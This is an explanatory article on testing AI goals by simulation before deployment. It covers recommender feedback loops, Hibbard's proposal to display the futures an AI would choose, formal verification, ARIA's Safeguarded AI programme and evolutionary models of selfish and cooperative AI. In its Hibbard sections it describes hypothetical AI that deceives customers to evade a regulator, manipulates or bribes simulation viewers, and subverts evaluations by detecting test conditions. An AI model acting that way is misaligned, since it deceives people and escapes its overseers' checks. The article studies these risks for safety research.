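# Simulating the effects of different AI goals before deployment: methods, uses and limits

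## What it means to simulate an AI system's goals

Before deploying an AI system, its makers can simulate the world in which it will act, change the system's goal, run the simulation again and compare the results. The system might rank posts in a social media feed, set prices, approve loans or answer questions. The simulation might be a few equations or a town of simulated residents. Social scientists have built artificial societies since the early 1970s, mostly to study people. Researchers who simulate AI goals use these methods, but they change the AI system's goal from run to run.

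A goal system is whatever determines which outcomes an AI system pursues. It can be a reward function (a formula that awards points during training), a ranking formula, a page of written instructions, or a set of unwritten dispositions that a model picked up in training. An objective is a goal that somebody has written down, usually as a quantity to maximise. A system's policy is the rule it uses to choose its actions. This technical term is unrelated to public policies, which are laws and government measures.

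An alternative to simulation is to release the system to some real users and observe what happens. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) compares the two approaches. Experiments on live platforms capture real behavior, but they are limited by platform rules, cover only short periods, and are hard to scale up. Simulations can explore hypothetical systems and long periods, but they rely on assumptions that may not hold in the real world.

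### Why the written goal is not enough

We can't predict what a feed will look like in a year from its objective alone, even a complete one such as "show people the posts they are most likely to click", because people adapt to the system. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) gives examples. People change the features an algorithm uses to classify them, and the interests of a feed's users come to depend on what the feed recommended earlier. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) analyses a mathematical model in which users' preferences move towards the content they are shown if they like it, and away from it if they dislike it. In that model, a recommender can get a high reward while learning very little about what people want, because it changes their preferences to match what it shows.

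*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which recommendations shape what users do, and the record of what they did becomes training data for the next version of the system. After a few updates, the system has been partly shaped by its own earlier recommendations.

Simulation can also show how goals set for individuals affect a group. The classic demonstration is a solitaire game that the economist Schelling (1971) described in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*. He scattered two kinds of counter at random over a board of 208 squares, leaving about a third of the squares empty. The goal he set for each counter was that at least half its neighbours should be of its own kind, and he moved any counter below that threshold to the nearest empty square that met it. A thoroughly mixed board could meet the threshold for every counter. Yet in one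 game the average share of like neighbours rose from 53% to about 83% for one kind and from 46% to about 80% for the other, and the share of counters with no opposite neighbours rose from about 10% to 40%. When the threshold was only about a third, little segregation appeared. Nobody could have predicted either result from the individual rule without playing the game.

It helps to separate three questions: how the AI will behave, how people will respond to it, and what society will look like as a result. These correspond roughly to the three layers of evaluation in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023): capability, human interaction and systemic impact. In the paper's example of misinformation, a test of the model alone can measure how often it produces false statements. Whether readers believe those statements depends on who is reading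 and how the application labels its output, and whether public trust in the media suffers depends on factors such as the strength of fact-checking institutions. Most of the evaluations that Weidinger and colleagues found in October 2023 covered only capability.

### The four parts of a simulation

Every simulation of this sort has an AI goal, simulated people or other agents, rules for the world they share, and a measure of the outcome. *T-RECS* (Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 15 simulation studies of algorithmic systems, and all 15 contained users, items for them to consume, and an algorithm between the two.

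The rules of the simulated world are the easiest part to overlook. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, give a formal definition that requires the modeller to specify the starting conditions, who can see what, who may act at each moment, and how actions change the world before the next step. If the modeller leaves one of these unstated, the software's defaults determine it.

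The outcome measure should usually differ from the AI's objective, since a system that maximises clicks will score well on clicks. When money is at stake, a common measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (every household has the same income) to 1 (one household has all the income). It equals the average income gap between two households picked at random, divided by twice the average income. For example, four households with incomes of 10, 20, 30 and 40 have a Gini coefficient of 0.25.

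### An invented example: one feed, two goals

The users, posts and numbers that follow are made up. In each round a feed shows each of four users one of two posts, a quarrel between public figures or a practical guide. Each user has a taste for quarrels, *t*, between 0 and 1, and clicks on a quarrel with probability *t* and on a guide with probability 1 − *t*. In surveys, users rate their satisfaction with quarrels at 0.4 and with guides at 0.6, regardless of what they click. The feed shows the post with the higher score:

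score = *w* × predicted clicks + (1 − *w*) × stated satisfaction

After each round, the user's taste moves by 0.1 towards the kind of post that appeared. The feed's goal is the single number *w*.

Real feeds work the same way, with many more terms. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that the core of a ranking algorithm is typically a weighted sum of predicted engagements, and that five of the seven platforms at their workshop already surveyed users about individual posts.

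Ben's taste for quarrels starts at 0.55. With *w* = 1, the quarrel scores 0.55 and the guide 0.45, so Ben gets the quarrel. With *w* = 0.3, the quarrel scores 0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.445 and the guide scores 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.555, so Ben gets the guide. The table lists the post each user gets, then the user's taste for quarrels afterwards.

| User (starting taste) | *w* = 1, round 1 | *w* = 1, round 2 | *w* = 0.3, round 1 | *w* = 0.3, round 2 |
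|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (0.40) | guide, 0.30 | guide, 0.20 | guide, 0.30 | guide, 0.20 |
| Ben (0.55) | quarrel, 0.65 | quarrel, 0.75 | guide, 0.45 | guide, 0.35 |
| Cleo (0.60) | quarrel, 0.70 | quarrel, 0.80 | guide, 0.50 | guide, 0.40 |
| Dev (0.80) | quarrel, 0.90 | quarrel, 1.00 | quarrel, 0.90 | quarrel, 1.00 |

Over the two rounds, the click-driven feed collects 5.5 expected clicks from its eight posts, and the other feed collects 4.9. Average satisfaction is lower with the click-driven feed, at 0.45 against 0.55. The average taste for quarrels starts at 0.59 and ends at 0.69 under *w* = 1 and at 0.49 under *w* = 0.3. But the gap between Ana and Dev doubles from 0.4 to 0.8 under both goals, so an analyst who measured only that gap would conclude that *w* makes no difference.

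Suppose the company launches with *w* = 1, dislikes the result and switches to 0.3. If it switches after one round, the feed goes back to showing Ben and Cleo guides. If it waits until after the second round, the switch changes nothing, because with *w* = 0.3 the feed shows quarrels to anyone whose taste exceeds about 0.73, and both of them have passed that point by then. This problem appears only when someone runs the scoring formula and the rule about tastes forward together.

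### Counterfactual runs and random seeds

The two halves of the table are counterfactual runs, which repeat the same simulation with only one thing changed, here the AI's goal. The toy feed contains no chance events, so one run of each version is enough. In most simulators, however, random draws determine events such as whether a user clicks, who meets whom and who moves first. A computer generates these draws from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed yields the same draws. In Schelling's game, one order of moves left about 40% of the counters with no opposite neighbours, while another order from the same starting board left two-thirds. Both boards ended up clearly segregated, but a single game would not have shown how much the degree of segregation varied.

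Researchers therefore repeat each version with many seeds, and often give both versions the same set. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, works out the benefit. With *n* seeds, the variance of the estimated difference between versions A and B is

variance with shared seeds = variance with separate seeds − (2/*n*) × covariance of A and B

When two versions of a simulation share random seeds, chance effects that shift both results in the same direction cancel when one result is subtracted from the other. Sharma used this method on a simulated economy of 100 households whose government learned its tax rates by trial and error, with and without the power to pay a universal basic income. When the government's objective combined output and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth by 0.039. Across 44 runs with shared seeds, the 95% confidence interval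 ran from a fall of 0.052 to a fall of 0.027. Treating the same runs as independent widened the interval to between a fall of 0.097 and a rise of 0.018, which is too wide to show whether the basic income had any effect.

Sharing seeds helps only if the seed controls most of the randomness, and with language models it may not. Amar (2026), in *MANGO Arena*, had four copies of a language model each run one company in a supply chain. The seed fixed customer demand, but the models' outputs remained random. Amar repeated GPT-6 Luna's games with identical seeds and settings and measured how much more the companies' orders swung than customer demand did. At the far end of the chain, the ratio was 8 in one game and 134 in its repeat. One batch of three seeds suggested that a fire at the supplier made the factory's orders swing about six times as much. The other batch showed almost no effect, although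 some failed calls to the model made its games without a fire less reliable. Three seeds were plainly too few to measure the effect. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025), a study of a simulated technology forum, used 30 runs with identical settings to distinguish steady patterns from chance results.

### Five kinds of simulator

The simplest simulators are equations for a whole population. Han and colleagues recommend a standard one, the replicator equation, for mixed societies of people and machines: d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*), where *x* is the share of the population that follows some behaviour, *f* is that behaviour's payoff, *f̄* is the average payoff across the population, and *t* here is time. A behaviour with an above-average payoff spreads. The modeller can add a group of artificial agents with fixed behaviour and solve for how the rest behave.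 In models of this type, a small fraction of unconditional cooperators can stabilise cooperation. Anyone can check the steps, but the equations don't represent individual people, with their histories and differences.

An agent-based model represents individual actors separately. They follow rules and interact, and their behaviour produces the group outcome, as on Schelling's board or in the invented feed. Because the rules are explicit, a researcher can change one and trace the consequences. But modellers have often assumed rules that seemed sensible to them, as Larooij and Törnberg (2025) recount in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*. A match with a real pattern also shows only that the rules *could* produce it. Schelling's counters separate without any organised discrimination, but this is not evidence that American cities became segregated without it.

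Reinforcement learning trains agents by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as possible. The modeller writes the reward, and the agents find their own behaviour. This suits the study of AI goals particularly well, because the goal is an explicit input and the resulting strategy may surprise the modeller. It also adds a source of randomness. Sharma's simulated governments seemed to settle into a few distinct tax regimes depending on the random seed, so a researcher who trained them only once could mistake one regime for the effect of the goal.

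In the fourth kind, a large language model generates each actor's choices from a description of the actor, its memory and its situation. These agents can converse, plan and handle situations that nobody has written a rule for. *Large Language Models for Agent-Based Modelling* (2025) describes this flexibility as an advantage and the agents' opacity as a drawback, because a researcher can seldom trace why an agent decided as it did. The AI under study may be one of these agents, with its goal given in a written instruction, or all the agents may be copies of it. When agents represent people, fluent dialogue is weak evidence that they decide as people would.

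In replay, a developer uses records of real interactions instead of invented people, puts a new system in the place of the old one, and looks at what it does. The situations are as realistic as possible, but the people in the records were reacting to the old system and cannot react to the new one. Lucherini and colleagues similarly note that testing recommenders on historical data suits fixed user behaviour, whereas a simulation lets the researcher vary that behaviour. Replay is therefore good for predicting how the AI will behave, but poor for predicting how people will respond or what society will look like.

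### Calibration, validation and robustness

Calibration means setting a simulation's parameters so that it reproduces known data. For example, the taste shift of 0.1 in the invented feed should come from records of how real users' clicks changed. A good fit is not enough, because agent-based models have so many adjustable parts that they can match nearly any data, as Larooij and Törnberg warn.

Validation means checking the simulation against facts that its makers did not use to build it. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* compares its 30 simulated months with 30 separate thirty-day windows from Voat, a real discussion site. The comparison covers activity, network structure, toxicity and repeated contact between users.

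A result is robust if it survives reasonable changes to the simulation's design. Li and Tao propose varying one component at a time, along with the seeds and the wording of any prompts, and reporting the whole spread of results. In the invented feed, for example, if tastes shift by 0.05 per round instead of 0.1, the click-driven feed still pushes Ben and Cleo past the point where a switch to *w* = 0.3 would bring them back to guides, but it takes four rounds to do so for both. The trap therefore survives this change, though the company has longer to notice it.

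## Hibbard's proposal to inspect the futures an AI would choose

In 2012 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a similar test for goals far more ambitious than the invented feed's. *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* describes a system that would take a proposed AI design, compute the future that best fulfils its goal according to its own predictions, and display that future so that people could search it for harm. The proposal is theoretical, and Hibbard left finding a computationally feasible version to later work.

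Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, illustrates the need with an imaginary corporation, Omniscience, which supplies everyone with an electronic companion. The corporation's central AI learns a model of human society too complex for any person to understand. The chief executive gives up trying to understand it and tells the AI to maximise profits. If the AI then finds a profitable but harmful action and a way to avoid the legal consequences, it will take that action.

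### From a goal to a displayed future

Hibbard took the mathematical framework from the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. At each time step, the AI, or agent, performs an action *a* and receives an observation *o* from its environment. The history, *h*, is the list of all actions and observations so far.

The system first needs a model of the world. A separate learning agent watches people and physical objects for a period that the designers set, then reports the program that most probably produced what it observed. It gives each candidate program *q* the score

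*P*(*h* | *q*) × 4^(−length of *q* in bits)

where *P*(*h* | *q*) is the probability that *q* would produce the observations in the history, given the actions in it. A better fit raises the score, and every extra bit of length divides it by four. Suppose a 10-bit program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, and the agent has observed 1, 0, 1. The fit is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. No program of 12 bits or more can win, since even a perfect fit would not make up for dividing the score by another 16. The search is therefore finite, as Hibbard proved. But the number of candidates doubles with each added bit, so nobody could search this way for a program that models human society.

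The learning agent must observe some actions to learn their effects, but letting it act could be dangerous. In Hibbard's scheme, it instead watches many separate AI agents act and talk with people. These agents have human-level ability and are already safe, so the scheme assumes much of the safety it is supposed to help achieve.

Next, the designers choose a utility function *u*, which gives every history a score from 0 to 1. This is the goal under test. The simulated agent uses it to value possible futures:

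*v*(*h*) = *u*(*h*) + *γ* × max over *a* of *v*(*ha*)

*v*(*ha*) = sum over *o* of *ρ*(*o* | *ha*) × *v*(*hao*)

Here *v* stands for value, *ha* is the history *h* followed by the action *a*, and *hao* is *ha* followed by the observation *o*. The term "max over *a*" is the value of the best available action. *ρ*(*o* | *ha*) is the learned model's probability of observing *o* after that action, so the second line is an expected value. The discount *γ* is at least 0 and less than 1, and makes later utility count for less. At each step the agent takes the action with the highest *v*(*ha*).

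At each step of the simulation, the agent acts, the model draws an observation at random with the probabilities *ρ*, and the simulation adds the action and observation to the history. This repeats until a fixed end date. The designers run the simulation many times to get a sample of futures.

For the display, Hibbard drew on Vis5D, a program Hibbard had helped write for exploring weather simulations. Viewers would zoom in on any part of the inhabited world, move forwards and backwards in time, and view several futures side by side. The system would also compute statistics such as people's future wealth and health. Designers could then change *u* or *γ* and look again.

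### How accurate the model must be

The simulated futures only need to show what the AI is trying to bring about, and Hibbard did not expect them to come true. In the 2012 design, the agent plans with the probabilities *ρ*, and the simulated world responds according to the same probabilities. The simulated world therefore behaves as the agent expects, so the display shows what the agent is trying to achieve even if real people would respond differently.

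The 2015 book extends the system to any policy, including policies that do not use these formulas. But a neural network may have learned its own expectations in training, so the display, which shows how the network acts in the designers' model, may not show the future it is aiming for.

The Omniscience example, with made-up numbers, can illustrate how wrong the model can be. The AI can run an honest advertising campaign, which yields a profit of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a deceptive one, which yields 0.9 if the regulator misses it and 0.1 if the regulator catches it. If the regulator catches it with probability *p*, the expected profit from deception is 0.9 − 0.8*p*. An AI that maximises profit therefore deceives whenever its model's estimate of *p* is below 0.5. The last column assumes that the AI learns the true *p* after release, for example by watching how the regulator treats its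 rivals.

| True *p* | *p* in the model | Expected profit from deception, in the model | Campaign on the display | Campaign after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.74 | deceptive | deceptive |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.58 | deceptive | deceptive |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.58 | deceptive | honest |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.42 | honest | deceptive |

A model that doubles the true risk, as in the second row, still exposes the deception. In the third row, the display wrongly predicts deception but correctly reveals the goal, because the released AI stays honest only while the regulator is watchful. In the fourth row, the display shows no sign of the bad goal. Running the model a thousand times wouldn't help, since the agent picks the honest campaign every time. Hibbard's repeated runs vary the random draws but not the model. Designers who also varied *p* from 0 to 1 would find the deception in half of the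 range.

The display also cannot show harms that the model leaves out. If the model tracks what customers buy but not what they owe, no value of *p* will reveal a campaign that drives them into debt. Even a harmless goal can lead to harm if the model is wrong. If an AI aims at good health but models a toxic drug as safe, the display will show healthy people. Hibbard concedes in the book that an agent can satisfy its designers' intentions only as accurately as it models its environment, and that every model of the environment is an approximation. A pleasant future on the display is therefore only weak evidence for a goal, although a harmful one is good evidence against it.

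Better prediction would help, but the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety, because errors in an agent's memory or in its evaluation of outcomes can also lead to unsafe decisions.

### The risks of running an AI in a simulation

The learned model may include the fact that people have built a test system with the agent inside it. If the agent's utility function refers to the real world, the agent may choose simulated actions that manipulate the people who will view them. To prevent this, Hibbard proposed defining the utility function only over the simulated world.

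The agent could still try to bribe a viewer by offering to work for them in the real world if they change the simulation in its favour. Hibbard therefore required every simulation to finish before anyone looks at it, and set utility to zero after the end date, so that nothing a viewer does later can benefit the agent. This cutoff distorts the last part of each simulation, when the agent acts as if nothing came afterwards, so Hibbard advised running the simulation past the period of interest. With *γ* = 0.9, for example, utility 44 steps ahead counts for about 1% of immediate utility, so designers might ignore roughly the last 44 steps. Hibbard did not claim to have fully solved these problems.

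The book adds that such an agent has no reason to behave well in the test to win release, because its goal concerns only the simulation. That may hold for a goal someone has written down. But nobody writes the dispositions a model picks up in training, so nobody can define them to apply only to a simulation. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) warns that tests cannot easily rule out a system that detects features unique to the test environment and subverts the evaluation.

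Hibbard thought the greatest risk came from the users. They would not need a bribe to see that the agent could serve their private purposes if they let it act in the real world. Hibbard compared this with nuclear weapons safety, where people may be the least reliable part, and recommended publishing the results of AI tests.

### From a display to a proof

Dalrymple and colleagues keep the world model but replace the viewers with a formal safety specification and a verifier. The specification defines which effects on the world are acceptable. The verifier must prove that the AI meets the specification within the world model, or at least bound the probability that it fails. They call an AI system with such a quantitative guarantee "guaranteed safe".

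They also grade the possible versions of each component. For world models, a trained black-box simulator is level 1, and causal models that experts have fully audited are level 3. For specifications, level 1 is a pool of human judges relying on their intuitions, which describes Hibbard's viewers well. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, where level 10 is a proof short enough for people to read and check. Only the top three verifier levels give strong guarantees, and looking through a sample of simulated futures would rank near the bottom.

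The main objection is that no adequate model of society exists, and the world may be too complex for anyone to build one. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable. They answer that the model can specify a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what people will do. The verifier must then show that the AI is safe under every behaviour in the set. For Omniscience, the verifier would have to check every *p* from 0 to 1, and would catch the deception that does not show in the fourth row of the table. This protects against wrong numbers, but not against a reaction that nobody thought to include. A very broad set may also rule out every useful AI.

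A guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, and a verifier proves a policy safe in the model for *n* steps, then the policy is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With *ε* = 0.001, that is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A guarantee over many steps therefore requires an extremely accurate model. It also requires knowing *ε*, which is hard to estimate for a society.

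Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to endanger humanity through complicated, reliable plans would need a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. But people may not be able to audit a model inside an AI. Omniscience, for example, has an excellent model of society that nobody can read. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes addressing this by having agents learn a predictive model and build a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier can analyse.

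Their most convincing reply is that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but they could still be false.

### What the Safeguarded AI programme had built by 2026

David Dalrymple became the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that runs from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The programme set out to show that AI could work under mathematical safety guarantees in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

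The plan has changed a lot since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency dropped the machine-learning part because ordinary frontier models seemed likely to gain many of the necessary abilities soon anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work into its toolkit for modelling and verification. It later cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, the new director, adds in her May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

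By December 2026 the toolkit was still under construction. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency was also funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. ARIA lists 22 theory projects that aim to define languages in which people and AI systems can write world models, specifications and proofs. Some applied teams have modelled small parts of the human world. One interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Another aimed to provide quantitative guarantees for AI that analyses business processes (University of Oxford, 2025).

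Verification has advanced much faster for software, where the relevant world is mostly code and hardware. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Even for software, a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions. Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* calls getting these right for a real system "genuinely hard".

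This work has barely begun to cover society. ARIA has funded six teams to explore how specifications and verification can be aligned with societal values and governance, and Ammann lists epidemiology and macroeconomics among the possible later applications. Causes in these fields are uncertain, so Ammann suggests that verifiers may have to check whether a model is consistent rather than correct.

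## Selfish, utilitarian and human-conscious AI in a model population

Hibbard's designers assume that the AI is already in use when they choose a goal and look at the future it leads to. But an AI that acts for individual people is only used if they choose it, and its goal affects whether they do. In *Norms for Beneficial A.I.* (2019; published in *AI Communications* in 2020), Fernandes, Santos and Lopes simulated a population in which people decide whether to let an AI act for them, and with what goal.

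The method comes from evolutionary game theory. People play a game, compare their earnings and tend to copy whoever is doing better, so behaviour that earns more will spread even if it harms the population as a whole.

### The game and what the AI knows

The population has 500 members, who play in pairs. Each player picks one of four actions, and each of the 16 possible combinations has its own random payoffs:

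first player's payoff = *R* + 0.2 × *z*₁ × |*R*|

second player's payoff = −*R* + 0.2 × *z*₂ × |*R*|

*R* is a random number between −3 and 3, and *z*₁ and *z*₂ are random numbers between 0 and 2. The first term moves wealth from one player to the other. The second creates new wealth, on average 0.3 per player per game, or about 150 over 500 games. The computer draws a new table of payoffs for every game.

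People see the table with errors. The average error in a payoff is about 1.7 for the best-informed people and 3.3 for the worst-informed, while the average size of *R* is 1.5. An AI sees the true table and predicts which action a person will take, but it can't predict another AI's action.

People play a Nash equilibrium of the table they see, which is a pair of actions where neither player would gain by changing only their own. If the table has no such pair, they choose the action that does best against a random opponent.

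### How each goal turns information into action

When playing against a person, a selfish AI picks the action that earns its owner the most. A utilitarian AI picks the action with the highest combined payoff for both players.

The human-conscious AI keeps running totals of what its human opponents have earned against it and what they would have earned against another person. If the first total is at least as large as the second, it considers only actions that earn its owner something; otherwise, it considers only actions that earn the opponent something. Among these, it takes the action with the highest combined payoff. If no action qualifies, it acts like the utilitarian AI.

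The study also includes a "Nash" AI, which plays as a person would but uses the true table. When two utilitarian AIs meet, they choose the combination with the highest total. Pairs of selfish, human-conscious or Nash AIs play a Nash equilibrium.

Fernandes and colleagues illustrate the game with a smaller table. The person's payoff comes first, and the brackets contain what the person sees.

| | AI plays left | AI plays right |
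|---|---|---|
| Person plays top | 0, 0 (seen as 0, −1) | −3, 1 (seen as −1, 3) |
| Person plays bottom | 1, −5 (seen as 0, −6) | −1, −1 (seen as −2, 0) |

The person thinks right is better for the AI in both rows and top is the better reply to right, so the person plays top. The selfish AI plays right, so its owner gains 1 and the person loses 3. The utilitarian AI plays left, so its owner and the person both get 0. The human-conscious AI plays right if its past opponents have done well enough, because its owner gains only from right. Otherwise it plays left.

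If the person had seen the true payoffs, they would have played bottom. The selfish AI would still have played right, and both players would have lost 1. The person's errors therefore lower their own payoff by 2 and raise the AI owner's payoff by 2.

### How adoption spreads

At each step the computer picks two members at random and works out their wealth, meaning what each earns from one game with every member of the population. The first member then copies the second with probability

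*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1 × *d*))

where *d* is the second member's wealth minus the first's. The probability is 50% when they are equally rich, 73% when the second is richer by 10, and over 99.9% when the second is richer by 100. Copying can mean adopting an AI, giving one up or switching to a different goal. A few members also switch at random.

People can adopt an AI only if their wealth is at least 37, a quarter of the average in a world without AI. This amount is called a price, but the model never deducts it from their wealth, so it works as an entry requirement.

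An equilibrium is a share of adopters that has no tendency to rise or fall. The share can stay constant because adopters and non-adopters are equally well off, or because the remaining non-adopters can't afford an AI.

### Selfish AI wins and creates no wealth

Fernandes and colleagues first let all the goals compete, starting with 90% of the population using no AI. By the end, 54% used selfish AI and 46% used none. Average wealth was 370 for adopters and −104 for non-adopters, compared with 149 for everyone in a world without AI. The average across the whole population was only about 152, so selfish AI had redistributed wealth and created almost none. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.17 to about 0.88, but this is not directly comparable with ordinary income figures because the coefficient can exceed 1 when some people have negative wealth.

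They then allowed only one type of AI at a time. The last row of the table shows what would happen if everyone had a utilitarian AI, which is not an equilibrium.

| AI available | Share of adopters | Non-adopters' wealth | Adopters' wealth | Average wealth | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 149 | – | 149 | 0.17 |
| Nash | 60% | 38 | 229 | 152 | 0.38 |
| Selfish | 25% | 31 | 510 | 151 | 0.70 |
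| Human-conscious | 40% | 172 | 168 | 170 | 0.15 |
| Utilitarian | 0% | 149 | – | 149 | 0.17 |
| Utilitarian for all | 100% | – | 378 | 378 | 0.08 |

If everyone used utilitarian AI, average wealth would be two and a half times as high as without AI, and slightly higher than what the selfish adopters earned in the open competition. But a utilitarian AI accepts a loss for its owner whenever the other player gains more, and selfish AIs and people don't do the same in return. Its users therefore do worse than their neighbours and abandon it. A developer who tested the utilitarian goal only in a population where everyone used it would get the best result in the table, but wouldn't find out that all its users would abandon it after release.

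A selfish AI earns its owner 510 when a quarter of the population has one, but only about 150 when everyone does, because nobody is left to exploit. When Fernandes and colleagues made AI free, the whole population adopted it, mostly in its selfish form, and ended up about as rich as before, with a Gini coefficient of 0.14. The severe inequality therefore depends on AI having a price. In the table, the wealth of non-adopters under selfish and Nash AI has fallen to about 37, which is too little to buy AI.

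Even free AI for everyone may not help everyone equally. In a separate model, members of a majority and a minority cooperate within their own group and act against the other. Everyone gets the same AI, which reduces their mistakes. If the majority is 75% of the population, both groups make mistakes 10% of the time, and the AI prevents all of these mistakes, the study's formulas give each member of the majority a gain of 0.25 and each member of the minority 0.15.

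### What human-conscious AI requires

With human-conscious AI, non-adopters end up 15% richer than in a world without AI, and adopters 13% richer. The two groups earn almost the same, so neither has much reason to copy the other, and equilibrium adoption stays at 40% even when the AI is free.

This works only if no other type of AI is available, since human-conscious AI loses to selfish AI in open competition. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that it needs external regulation. Their model represents regulation by leaving out the other types, with no inspectors and no cheating. A real regulator would have to ban even the Nash AI, which plays like a well-informed person but reduces non-adopters' wealth from 149 to 38. It would also have to find out what goal an AI has, and might not be able to tell from a single game, since the human-conscious AI in the example above sometimes makes the same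 move as the selfish one.

However, the regulator should not make human-conscious AI compulsory. The extra wealth comes from games between an AI and a person. When everyone uses human-conscious AI, average wealth falls back to 149, because two of these AIs play each other for their own gain.

The AI must also correctly estimate what its opponents would have earned against another person. And because it adds all its opponents' earnings together, it protects them only on average, so someone with poor information could lose repeatedly while others' gains offset those losses.

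### Choosing partners

People in the 2019 model have to play everyone, including those who exploit them. *Adoption Dynamics and Societal Impact of AI Systems in Complex Networks* (Fernandes, Santos and Lopes, 2020) placed 1,000 people in a network where they play only those they are linked to. When the links were fixed, the result was much the same as in the 2019 model, with about 30% using selfish AI at the expense of everyone else.

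Members could then drop a bad partner and link to a random new one. Utilitarian and human-conscious AI survived only when members had at least 99 chances to change partners for every chance to copy someone. In that case, each of the four AI types ended up with roughly a quarter of the population. But the utilitarian AIs had an average of 14 links while everyone else had fewer than one, and average wealth was 10.2 for users of utilitarian AI and 0.25 for users of selfish AI. The utilitarian AIs prospered by linking to each other and cutting off everyone else, even though their goal was the good of all. The model assumes that members know which types of partner are bad for them.

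### Copying, and goals that respond to behaviour

Other models use the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023) added two kinds of AI to a human population: a Samaritan AI that always cooperates and a discriminatory AI that cooperates only with cooperators. When people paid little attention to earnings in choosing whom to copy, the Samaritan AI increased human cooperation more, because it gave people a cooperator to copy. When earnings mattered a lot, the discriminatory AI increased it more, because it rewarded only cooperators. The better goal depends on how much earnings influence whom people copy, and Booker and colleagues call for large experiments to test this.

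Imitation is strong in the 2019 model. Its members compare total earnings from 500 games, so even small differences per game make copying almost certain. In the fixed network, members play only about four games each on average, so copying is much more random, but selfish AI still wins. Its success therefore doesn't seem to depend on strong imitation.

In Hintze and Adami (2024), *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, people don't copy the AI. Players can each pay 1 into a pot, which the game multiplies by *r* and shares equally. Forcing the AI agents to contribute didn't change people's behaviour. Players who controlled the agents made them contribute, but became no more willing to contribute themselves. Only agents that mimicked the player changed people's behaviour. In a group of five, a player normally gains by contributing only if *r* is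 at least 5, but if half of the player's partners are mimics, the threshold falls to about 1.7. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) similarly finds that, when people closely copy successful players, an AI that adapts its offers to the other side promotes fairness better than one that is always fair.

### When people's preferences change too

In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) model a population in which people choose between a "moral" AI that can only cooperate and an unconstrained one, and everyone can see which AI the other side chose. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who want to cooperate if the other side probably will. With the paper's example payoffs, nobody cooperates without AI unless conditional cooperators make up at least half the population, but with moral AI, cooperation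 starts at just over a sixth because others can see that its users are unable to defect.

If conditional cooperators are 30% of the population, about 53% of them adopt the moral AI, according to the paper's formulas. Conditional cooperators then earn 1.10 on average and selfish people earn 1.64, because selfish people exploit the moral AI's users. Ao and Wu assume that the type with higher earnings becomes more common. Conditional cooperators therefore decline to a sixth of the population, and by then nobody uses the moral AI.

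A cooperative AI can attract users if other people can see its constraint, a possibility the 2019 model leaves out, but it may not keep them. Giving people the right to refuse partners can help it do so. In one equilibrium, everyone adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't, so selfish people gain no advantage. But selfish people still gain an advantage in other equilibria.

Models of selection among AI systems support the same conclusion. According to *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), alignment that puts a system at a competitive disadvantage can survive only if people specifically reward aligned systems. In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), selfish variants quickly replace simple altruists, and enforcement against selfish agents delays this but doesn't prevent it. Selection can also favour traits that nobody meant to reward, as it did among language-model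 agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026).

### Evidence from real people

Han and colleagues point out that these models usually treat AI agents as independent, although many may act for the same company. They also note that researchers still need ways to connect short experiments with long-run evolution.

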